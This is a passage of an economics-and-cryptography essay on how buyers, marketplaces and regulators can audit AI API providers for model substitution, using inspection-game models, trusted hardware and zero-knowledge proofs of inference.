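A provider loses money or customers only if somebody runs the test. The contracts so far assume that the auditor announces an audit rate and keeps to it. Border and Sobel point out that a real auditor might not, because under their best scheme nobody lies and the principal already knows what each audit will show. The principal also has to pay for the audit and then give the honest agent a rebate, so skipping the audit saves both expenses.

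A buyer of model access has the same problem. Suppose the buyer announces that it will test one month in ten, at $5 a test, with a penalty large enough to deter cheating. If the threat works, no test will find cheating, and the buyer could save $5 by skipping each one. A provider that expects the buyer to skip the tests will start to cheat.

A long relationship or a reputation to protect might keep an auditor to its word, but Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits* that it is extremely difficult to monitor whether a principal is following a random audit policy. An auditor that has a 10% chance of testing each month has a 28% chance of running no tests in a year, so a year without tests is weak evidence that it broke its policy.

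### The game without commitment

Suppose that each month the provider decides whether to substitute a cheaper model. Substitution saves it $20 and costs the buyer $50 in worse answers. The buyer doesn't see this decision, but can pay $5 for an exact audit. If the audit shows a substitution, the buyer gets $50 back.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the provider is always honest, the buyer stops auditing, so the provider starts to cheat. If the provider always cheats, the buyer audits every month, so the provider becomes honest again. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random. Let x be the probability that the provider cheats and p the probability that the buyer audits. The buyer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

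x × $50 = $5,

and the provider is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

p × $50 = $20.

The provider therefore cheats 10% of the time, and the buyer audits 40% of the time. If the provider cheated more often, the buyer would audit every month, and if it cheated less often, the buyer would never audit.

On average, the buyer's audits recover exactly what they cost, so its loss is 10% of $50, or $5 a month, the same as the cost of auditing every month. If the buyer could commit to auditing slightly more than 40% of months, the provider would always be honest and the audits would cost about $2 a month. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of advantage leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing and committing to a strategy.

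Auditing an honest provider may have other costs, such as the time spent on a dispute after a mistaken accusation. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, include such a cost in a version of this game between two language models, one of which answers questions while the other decides whether to audit the answers. If a is the cost of an audit, B the auditor's reward for catching a cheat and d the extra cost of auditing an honest party, the equilibrium probability of cheating is

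(a + d)/(B + d).

With d = $20, the provider in the example would cheat 36% of the time instead of 10%.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn that players who adjust gradually may never settle at the equilibrium. A provider and a buyer who learn from experience might go through spells of heavy cheating and heavy auditing. Agarwal and colleagues' system uses a controller that keeps changing the two models' rewards to hold the models near the outcome with honest answers and few audits. This reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52%.

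### Where the fine goes

Now suppose the state fines a caught provider $150 in addition to the $50 refund. The provider is indifferent when p × $200 = $20, so the buyer now needs to audit only 10% of the time. But the provider still cheats 10% of the time, because the buyer still pays $5 for an audit and recovers only the $50 refund when it catches cheating.

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis called ignoring how an opponent will react the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to go out can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather does not react to anyone's plans, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do react. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium.

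This seems to contradict Becker, but the difference comes mostly from their assumptions. Becker assumes that society can choose a probability of conviction and hold it there, whereas Tsebelis assumes that the police keep adjusting to the amount of crime. Tsebelis's result also depends on the police not collecting the fine. If the buyer in the example keeps the fine, a larger one makes each audit more rewarding, and cheating falls.

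| Fine on top of the $50 refund | Audit rate | Cheating if the state keeps the fine | Cheating if the buyer keeps the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| $150 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| $1,950 | 1% | 10% | 0.25% |

*Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* (Boyer, 2001) models insurance customers who exaggerate real losses. The legal system punishes those the insurer catches, and the insurer receives none of the money. The size of the penalty then has no effect on the best insurance contract, and some fraud always remains. Boyer considers the remaining fraud a point in the model's favor, because models with full commitment predict no insurance fraud.

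Letting the auditor keep the fine works less well when the test makes errors. In the Gemma example, the false-alarm rate was 0.3% and the penalty was about $1,000 per flag. An auditor who kept the penalty would expect to collect $3 a month from a provider it knew to be honest, far more than the test costs. It would have no reason to skip a test, but its income would come from false accusations. It would also prefer a worse test, because one that wrongly flagged the same provider 6.9% of the time would bring in $69 a month. The auditor's share of the fine should therefore be small, and someone else should choose the test.

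### Contracts that make auditing worthwhile

A principal that cannot promise to audit can still write a contract that will make it want to audit. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) works out how this changes the rest of the contract when a principal buys goods from an agent whose production cost is private. *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Khalil, 1991) gives the full model. The cost is either high or low, an audit reveals it exactly, and an agent caught lying pays the principal a penalty set by law.

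Suppose the agent's cost is equally likely to be $2 or $3 per unit. The principal pays whatever cost the agent claims, and orders 20 units if the claim is $3. A low-cost agent that lies gains $20 if it is not audited. If it is audited, it receives only its true cost and pays a $30 penalty. An audit costs the principal $5 and, if it exposes a lie, is worth $50 (the $20 overcharge plus the $30 penalty). In equilibrium, the principal audits 40% of all high-cost claims, and 10% of all high-cost claims are false.

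If the principal orders 30 units instead of 20, exposing a lie is worth $60, so the share of false claims falls to 8.3%. Lying also becomes more tempting, so the audit rate must rise to 50%. Khalil proves that the best contract orders more from a high-cost agent than the principal would want if costs were public. The extra units are wasteful in themselves, but they make the principal's threat to audit more believable.

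A principal who can commit instead orders less from agents who claim a high cost, which makes lying less tempting and lets the principal audit less often. If it ordered 10 units in the example, an audit rate of 25% would be enough to deter lying. This is why Khalil finds more auditing without commitment than with it. In his model, both cheating and auditing approach zero as the penalty grows, as in the last column of the table.

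Khalil's thesis also covers a hidden action, which is closer to a provider's choice of model. An agent who shirks always produces a bad result, and one who works hard sometimes does too. The principal investigates only if the result is bad, and an agent caught shirking gets no pay.

Suppose that half of all hard work ends badly, an investigation costs $5, and the agent gets $50 after a bad result. The principal investigates only if at least 10% of bad results come from shirking. In equilibrium exactly 10% do, so the agent shirks about 5% of the time. If the payment after a bad result rises to $100, the agent shirks only about 2.6% of the time, because the principal now saves twice as much by exposing shirking. Khalil shows that if the principal values effort highly enough, the best contract may pay more for bad results than for good ones.

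A buyer of model access might want to refuse payment for bad answers and also audit the provider that sent them. These policies conflict if the buyer's only remedy is to withhold payment, because a buyer that has already refused to pay has nothing left to recover and so no reason to spend money on an audit.

Khalil assumes that the principal can hide an investigation's result, and that agents expect the principal to reveal only results that show shirking. This rules out the bonuses that Mookherjee and Png recommend for agents whom an audit finds honest. A buyer who promised a provider $12 more after a clean audit could avoid paying by not disclosing the audit.

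In *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986), Reinganum and Wilde dropped the assumption that the tax office can commit to auditing. In an earlier working paper, *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), they assumed that the office knows only how likely each income is, and that it is more likely to discover a taxpayer's true income if it puts in more effort. In equilibrium, taxpayers with higher incomes understate them less, and the office puts less effort into checking higher reports. Border and Sobel's audit rates also fall with reported income, but taxpayers in their model report truthfully.

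A provider's report never varies, so an auditor cannot sort providers in this way. Reinganum and Wilde's comparison between groups is more useful. Groups of taxpayers with better opportunities for high income understate it more, and the tax office investigates them more. An auditor could likewise concentrate on hosts that advertise large models with cheap, similar substitutes, since they have the most to gain from substituting.

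### Why debt works without commitment

Random audits are cheaper than certain ones in Townsend's model, yet loan contracts almost never use them. Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, attribute this to a lack of commitment. They prove that simple debt is the best contract when the parties can go back on their plans, and random schemes are best when they cannot.

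Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, describes the model step by step.

1. A risk-neutral borrower and lender sign a contract.
2. The borrower privately learns what the project has earned.
3. The borrower makes a voluntary payment, which may be zero and which neither the borrower nor a court can take back.
4. The lender works out what the payment reveals about the earnings and decides whether to go to court. This costs both sides money, and the court can seize most of what the borrower has left.

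Between the last two steps, the borrower and lender can renegotiate. If the contract calls for a random chance of enforcement, the borrower can offer a little more money to lower that chance. Both sides may accept, because they save the cost of going to court. But a borrower who expects to make such a deal has less to fear from lying.

Debt gives the lender and borrower little to renegotiate. Everyone who can pay owes the same amount, so the lender learns from a full payment only that the borrower could afford it. After a default, the lender wants to go to court even without having committed to it. In the earlier loan example, where returns ranged evenly from 0 to 100 and the borrower owed 40, a borrower in default has 20 on average. An audit costs 5, so the lender expects to gain 15 from it. But in the example where the lender audited half of the reports of low income, an honest borrower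 owed 20 whether or not the lender audited, so a lender who believed the reports would gain nothing from auditing.

The proof requires that the borrower keep a small positive amount after enforcement, and that the average recovery from defaulting borrowers, after costs, exceed the lowest possible return. The lender can then expect more from the court than from a settlement that every defaulting borrower could afford.

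This solution does not carry over well to hosted models, because a buyer who audits an honest provider gets nothing, whereas a lender who audits an honest borrower in default still collects whatever money there is. A contract could change this by making the provider pay for audits. In Lacker's *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement* (1989), one party can call on a court that uncovers the facts and enforces payment. That party must want to call on the court when the time comes, so the audited party has to bear the cost. An API provider could pay the buyer $6 for each $5 audit, up to five a year. The buyer would then want to run all five, however honest it believed the provider to be.

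### Handing the decision to someone else

Border and Sobel suggest two ways for their brigands to make a promise believable. They could swear by a strong and vindictive god, if everyone knew that the god existed. Or they could pay a bureaucracy to follow the announced schedule even when the brigands would rather not.

*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) analyzes the second method for income tax. The government in its model can commit only to broad totals, because the public cannot see in detail how it divides the audit budget. If the government runs the audits itself, it does worse than it would with full commitment, but it can match that result by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on the same totals.

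A group of buyers could use this idea by paying a testing firm $6 for each completed test, up to a yearly limit. If a test cost the firm $5 to run, it would earn $1 by running the test and nothing by skipping it, whatever it believed about the provider. Its pay should not depend on how many providers it flags, or the firm would gain from false alarms. The buyers would also have to sign for a fixed term, since they would be tempted to cancel once the provider seemed honest.

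The buyers would still need to know that the firm had run the tests. A public lottery could help. Answers can be tested after they arrive, so the buyers could save theirs and let a lottery number drawn after the end of each month decide whether the firm tests them. The provider could not know the outcome while answering requests, and anyone could later check which months the lottery selected and whether the firm published a result for each. The firm could still invent a result, but if the model's weights are open, others can repeat the test on the same answers.

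Pollrich proposes a different use for a third party. A principal who learns too much from the agent's report no longer wants to audit. In Khalil's model, the principal stays uncertain enough to audit only because the agent sometimes lies. Pollrich instead has the agent report to a mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and so remains uncertain enough to want an audit.

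Mediation would not help with an ordinary API contract, because a provider that always reports the advertised model gives the mediator nothing to hide. It might help with the two-price contract, in which the provider sometimes admits to using a fallback. A marketplace could receive these reports and choose the buyer's payment terms at random, but this would make bills much harder to understand.

The auditor may also need checking. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of overseeing accounting firms. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. The act moved oversight of public companies' audits to an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In the paper's model, a peer reviewer gets a private hint about whether an audit has failed but cannot commit to checking that audit. The public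 inspector gets no hint but commits in advance to a fixed amount of checking.

Let b be the share of bad projects that the accounting firm catches, at a cost of kb²/2, and let a be the chance that the overseer discovers a bad project the firm has missed, at a cost of ca²/2. Suppose the firm loses 0.8k if the overseer exposes a failure, and investors lose 0.8c if nobody does. The firm then catches about 15% of bad projects when the overseer is a reviewer whose hints are worthless, 19% when it is the public inspector, and 32% when it is a reviewer whose hints are always right. Peer review is therefore better than public inspection only if the reviewers' hints are good enough. Higher checking costs favor the public inspector because they make a reviewer reluctant to follow up suspicions.

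### Who could audit an API provider

| Auditor | Who pays | Who else benefits | Can the provider refuse? | Can outsiders see that audits took place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The buyer | Other customers, who pay nothing | Only by closing the account | Only if the buyer publishes them |
| Marketplace | The marketplace, or buyers through its fees | Honest hosts, and the hosts' direct customers | Yes, but it may lose its listing | Only if the marketplace publishes them |
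| Hired auditor | Whoever hires it | Customers who did not contribute | It can withhold internal records unless a contract requires them | Yes, if the contract requires publication |
| Rival host or model developer | The rival or developer | All customers and honest hosts | It can close an account that it recognizes | Only if the rival or developer publishes them |
| Public body | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | Everyone | Not where the law gives the body access | Usually, through public reports |

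Small buyers make weak auditors because each has little to gain from a test. Suppose cheating costs a buyer $10 a month and a test costs $5. If the buyer can recover the full $10, a test is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that the provider is cheating, so in equilibrium the provider cheats half the time. If 100 such buyers share one test and all get refunds, the test is worthwhile at a 0.5% chance of cheating, but each buyer would rather let another pay for the test.

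A marketplace can act for all its buyers at once, if it cares about their losses. OpenRouter is not held responsible when its hosts cheat, so its main reason to test them is that dissatisfied buyers might leave. A marketplace may lose little revenue by removing a cheating host, because most of that host's buyers can switch to another host on the same site, but it would lose much more if that host were the only one offering a popular model.

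A hired auditor has the equipment and skill that most buyers lack, but the provider may try to buy its silence. If substitution saves a provider $1,000 a month, it could easily outbid a buyer who pays $6 a test. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor can be useless if its independence is fairly easy to compromise. Even very stiff penalties for fraud do not then make auditing worthwhile. Buyers would be safer if they, rather than the provider, chose and paid the auditor, and if other people could repeat the tests.

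Staking systems already use hired verifiers. Researchers have also audited providers, for example by testing shadow APIs. Researchers probably get more credit for exposing fraud than for publishing clean results, so they are more likely to investigate suspicious services once than to check reputable ones every month.

Developers of open-weight models may have the least trouble with commitment, because they want to find accidental faults as well as fraud. Moonshot, for example, checks the hosts of its Kimi models. If one test in twenty finds a fault, and fixing it is worth $100 to the developer, a $5 test pays for itself even when no host ever cheats. The developer then has a reason to keep testing hosts that have been honest for years.

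Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it checks. Other rivals have a similar conflict of interest, because they have a reason to publish results that make a competitor look bad. But like the peer reviewers in *Audit the Auditors*, rival hosts may recognize a suspicious answer that an outsider would miss. Moonshot reduces the conflict by publishing its tools, so an accused host or its customers can repeat the test.

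A public body could commit to auditing most easily, because it can set its budget and number of inspections before it sees how providers behave. It does not need to recover money from each test, and if taxes fund it, no customer can avoid contributing. The accounting board is a working example. For hosted models with open weights, a regulator could buy answers through ordinary accounts and test them against those weights without the provider's help. With closed weights, it would need the power to demand the provider's records. The European rules that let a court or regulator require proof of a factual claim come close to this, but they do not oblige anyone to keep checking.

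## Proofs and trusted hardware when only the provider holds the model

Even a public body that is bound to keep auditing cannot run the identity tests described so far on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because they need a reference model and only the developer has the weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, a statistical audit of a closed model can only compare the API with its own past answers. That can show that the API has changed, but not that it serves the advertised model. The audit would miss a developer that had served a cheaper model from the first day, because every later sample would match the first one. It might also flag an improvement if a developer repaired a fault, as Anthropic did in September 2025.

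Resellers are easier to check than the developer, because a buyer can use the developer's own API in place of the reference model. Zhang and colleagues did this with official APIs when they tested shadow APIs. When the developer is the provider, a buyer can still pay for measured quality but needs the developer's help to find out which model answered.

Townsend's model assumes that the borrower cooperates. Once the cost of verification is paid, the lender learns the borrower's income, and the borrower cannot refuse or hand over false books. An API provider could refuse an audit or supply false evidence.

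### Fingerprints of hidden weights

Falsified records are the easier problem. Before selling any answers, the provider can commit to one model by publishing a weight fingerprint, a short cryptographic value computed from all of the model's weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same one. The fingerprint also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the model can stay private.

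A fingerprint does not show which model produced a particular answer. The provider can show this with trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof of every answer, or proofs of a few answers that an auditor picks at random.

### Chips that attest what they run

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a buyer uses one. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. The buyer's software compares this with published fingerprints of public source code, then sends an encrypted prompt that only the protected machine can read. The encryption prevents a provider from showing the buyer an attestation from one machine and answering from another. To cover the model as well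 as the software, the attested code also has to check the fingerprint of the weights it loads.

The cost depends heavily on the setup.

- Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip. Protection cut throughput by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy API works.
- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that replies took about 21% longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B.
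- On Nvidia's newer B200, throughput fell by 1 to 3% with careful configuration and by 30 to 40% with standard settings, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the lower figure.

In the earlier deterrence example, the advertised model costs the provider $0.0025 per request. A 3% loss of throughput adds about $0.00008, slightly less than the $0.0001 per request it costs to audit one request in 100 at one cent each. That added cost lets the buyer check every request, so withholding payment for unattested answers would be enough to deter substitution.

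The buyer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the things the buyer must trust as the maker's signing keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. The provider also has the chip in its own building, so it has more chances to tamper with it than most attackers do. Nvidia's system does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a company that serves its models on those would have to move them to Nvidia chips to use it.

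Some companies already sell inference on trusted hardware. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which advertise it mainly as a way to keep prompts private. Hosts that use trusted hardware carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the subject.

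Attestation identifies the code a machine is running but does not make that code safe. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and found signs of a breach or misuse. The incident doesn't show that the protected machines themselves failed.

### Proving that a model wrote an answer

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the buyer does not need to trust a chip. The provider proves that the fingerprinted weights, applied to this prompt, produce this answer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the buyer learns nothing else about the weights.

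Roughly, the provider writes down every intermediate number in the computation and equations that link them, such as "this number is the product of those two". It then encodes the list so that a single false entry would change most of the encoded version. The verifier checks a few random positions, which will almost certainly expose an error. A proof is therefore itself a kind of random audit of the steps in one computation.

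Writing the computation in this form takes a lot of processing. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, performs more than 100 million multiplications in one pass. Some of a model's operations, including the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, are not additions and multiplications, so the provider has to rebuild them from simpler steps. The equations also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips get their speed from approximate decimals.

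Progress has been fast. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

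- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Computing the weight fingerprint takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

Proving 1,000 tokens from this model took 14.3 hours before FlashProve, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

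The last multiple in the list may overstate the burden, because Song says the comparison is with the time the model takes to read a prompt, and models write much more slowly than they read. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour (an assumption), proving 1,024 tokens costs about 0.8 cents, close to the one cent the deterrence examples assume for an audit. Proving every request would still cost more than the $0.003 the buyer pays for an answer, and a buyer who sent a million such requests a month would also have to download 19 terabytes of proofs. Proving only one request in 10,000 would cost almost nothing.

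FlashProve is still a prototype, which Anthropic calls "intermediate progress". The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's main guarantees, but does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. *Sable* (2026) points out that FlashProve works with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, is a small share of the work. Many real requests are far longer. *Sable* also describes a system with similar overhead per weight to FlashProve, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it is better suited to models with open weights.

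Song's more basic objection is that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, not the one that a commercial API runs. The two versions' outputs can differ in long answers or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then cannot prove the answer it gave.

*FlashProve-Next* is Song's attempt to fix this. It leaves the API's software unchanged, records parts of the real computation, and afterwards proves a random sample of them to within a rounding tolerance. The fingerprint covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights, so it would catch some of the savings that a test of the model's identity misses. Under the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Song argues that realistic cheating would exceed this 50% limit, since a request sent to a cheaper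 model fails throughout. Lowering the limit to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples.

The random draw causes trouble here too. In Townsend's model, the borrower must not be able to repeat the draw from the urn, but a provider that derives the draw from its own records can alter them slightly and draw again until it gets a convenient sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts, which requires 315 samples per answer. If an outsider supplies the random number, 153 are enough, although the guarantee is somewhat weaker.

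Other methods take much less computation because they prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI* records a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a sampled path through the network. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so repeated audits would gradually disclose a closed model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their scheme adds less than 1% to the provider's running time on Llama 2.

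### Random requests that the provider must prove

IMMACULATE, published by Guo and colleagues in February 2026, combines weight fingerprints with random audits. Because a provider gains little unless it cheats on a substantial share of requests, the method lets it run its normal software almost all of the time and prove only the few answers that an auditor picks.

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the advertised model at full precision.
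2. For every request, it logs the scores (logits) behind each choice the model makes, such as the next token. It sends the buyer a fingerprint of this log along with the answer, so it cannot rewrite the log later.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. After receiving an answer, it reveals that it is the auditor and demands a proof.
4. The provider recomputes the answer with the fingerprinted model, forcing it to make the same choices as before, and measures how far the logged scores are from the recomputed ones at each step.
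5. It proves that it did this correctly, and that the answer and the token count match the log.

The auditor receives only the spread of these distances, which Guo and colleagues call the logit distance distribution. Even an honest provider's distances are not all zero, because rounding changes the scores slightly. Forcing both runs to make the same choices keeps a tiny rounding difference from making them diverge.

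The next table shows the share of steps at which the distance exceeded 0.1, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The cheaper models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| Advertised model | Honest, 16-bit | 8-bit copy | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested |

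The gap between honest service and an 8-bit copy is large, whereas tests from outside could barely detect such copies. Guo and colleagues flag a single answer if too many of its distances are large. At an estimated false-alarm rate of under one in 100,000, this caught 1.3 to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies and 42 to 99% of answers from cheaper models. A few thousand requests were too few to measure this false-alarm rate directly, so they extrapolated it from the largest distances they saw.

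The number of audits follows from these rates. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches 1% of cheated answers. One audit then exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and N audits all miss with probability 0.999^N. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this has to be at most 5%, so

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

The 1% figure is conservative even for 8-bit copies. If each check has a 42% chance of catching an answer from a cheaper substitute model, about 70 audits are enough.

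An auditor that runs 3,000 audits a day, with one false alarm per 100,000, would flag an honest provider about once a month. Guo and colleagues therefore propose rejecting a provider only after four flags in a day. An honest provider has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching that threshold on a given day. The higher threshold also makes cheating harder to detect. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests has only about a 35% chance of being rejected on a given day, but its chance of avoiding rejection for a month is about two in a million.

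Keeping the logs lowered throughput by 0.3 to 1%. Each audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. For an API with a billion requests a day, 3,000 audits take less than 0.3% of a day's work. For the earlier provider with a million requests a month, they would take longer than answering all of that month's requests. A small host could run the 70 audits needed to catch a cheaper model, but probably not the 3,000.

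The prototype also still depends partly on trusted hardware, because it runs the recomputation inside a protected area of an Intel processor and relies on that chip instead of a cryptographic proof. The provider doesn't need to buy particular GPUs but must still trust a chip maker. FlashProve is fast enough to suggest that a cryptographic proof may become practical for this step. However, FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, which would first have to be made compatible with the full-precision comparison.

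IMMACULATE can also check bills, which outside tests cannot. Some providers charge for reasoning tokens they never show the buyer, so the buyer can't detect an inflated count from the text. An earlier system, CoIn, checks fingerprints of the hidden tokens and detected up to 94.7% of false counts, according to *From Models to Services*. Guo and colleagues object that a provider could pass that check by generating plausible filler with a cheaper model. Their own proof ties the count to the advertised model's choices.

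### What still has to be true

| Premise | Trusted hardware on every request | Proof of every answer | Random proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check identifies the model that answered | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, if the proved version matches the one served | Only with high probability, over many audits |
| The provider cannot single out audits | Yes | Yes | Only if audits look ordinary until the answer arrives |
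| The auditor can be dishonest without doing harm | Mostly, since buyers can check for themselves | Mostly, since anyone can check | No |
| The fingerprinted model is the advertised one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The provider takes part | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Checking every answer also reduces the commitment problem. A buyer's software can verify an attestation automatically and refuse to pay without one, so the buyer saves almost nothing by skipping the check and needs no fine as a reason to check.

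Proving only randomly chosen answers depends much more on the auditor. If anyone can verify the proofs, the auditor cannot easily invent a failure, but it could still tell the provider in advance which requests to answer properly. If the auditor reveals itself after each answer, the provider also learns which accounts belong to it. Ordinary buyers could avoid this by letting a public lottery choose which of the requests they had already sent require proofs.

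The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. A developer could fingerprint the cheaper model, advertise it under the expensive one's name, and still give a valid proof for every answer. Anyone can check the fingerprint if the weights are open, but if they are closed, somebody has to connect the fingerprint to what buyers think they are getting. An outside evaluator could do this by running its tests through the API, demanding proofs, and publishing the scores next to the fingerprint. Buyers would then know that their answers came from the model with those scores, which is probably what most of them mean by its name. A developer that later switched to a weaker model would need a new fingerprint, which everyone could see. Constantin mentions a related use, in which evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one being served.

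### When a provider refuses

Once a provider has joined an audit scheme, the contract can deal with its refusal of a single audit, but it has to treat a missing proof as a failed audit. Suppose a failed audit cost the provider $20 but a missing proof cost it only a $0.003 refund. A cheating provider would then refuse every audit that would expose it, so the real penalty would be $0.003.

Honest providers will sometimes fail to produce a proof, but they can absorb the penalties if failures are rare. At an audit rate of 1 in 10,000 and a penalty of $20, a provider that fails to prove one audited answer in 1,000 loses $0.000002 per request on average, or 0.4% of the $0.0005 profit in the example. If it fails to prove one in ten, it loses 40%. Song aims for fewer than one failure in a million, partly for secrecy, because whether a proof succeeds can depend on values hidden inside the model, and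 an outsider who sees enough failures can learn something about those values.

Refusing to join at all is harder to interpret. According to a standard economic argument, if proof is cheap, only cheats will end up refusing to provide it. The most honest providers offer proof to stand out, so buyers trust the remaining ones less. The best of those then have a reason to offer proof too, and the process repeats among the rest.

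The argument fails if honest providers have other reasons to refuse, and at present they have many. Proofs are slow, the software is new, trusted hardware excludes some chips, and a developer may fear that a flaw in the system would leak its weights. Suppose one provider in 100 cheats and all cheating providers refuse.

| Share of honest providers that refuse | Chance that a refusing provider cheats |
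|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |

Hosts on trusted hardware carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so the market is close to the first row, and a refusal is almost no evidence of cheating. Agreement is also imperfect evidence of honesty, because a provider might attest the machines behind one expensive tier and cheat on the rest, or fingerprint the wrong model.

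A refusal would be stronger evidence of substitution if the provider had taken part before and withdrew while its rivals continued. Buyers can also make refusals more informative by removing the innocent reasons for them. If a buyer offers to pay for the proofs, or pays 5% more for attested answers when attestation costs the provider 3%, expense no longer explains a refusal. A provider that was saving 80% of its costs by substituting a cheaper model would still turn the offer down. Staking systems like those Shang and colleagues study go further and require providers to consent to audits before joining.

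The law can specify how to treat a provider's refusal to prove its claims without inferring whether the provider is honest, as the European rules on unproven claims do. Until recently, a developer with closed weights could have objected that proving its claims would require revealing those weights, its most valuable secret. A working zero-knowledge proof would remove that excuse by keeping the weights private.
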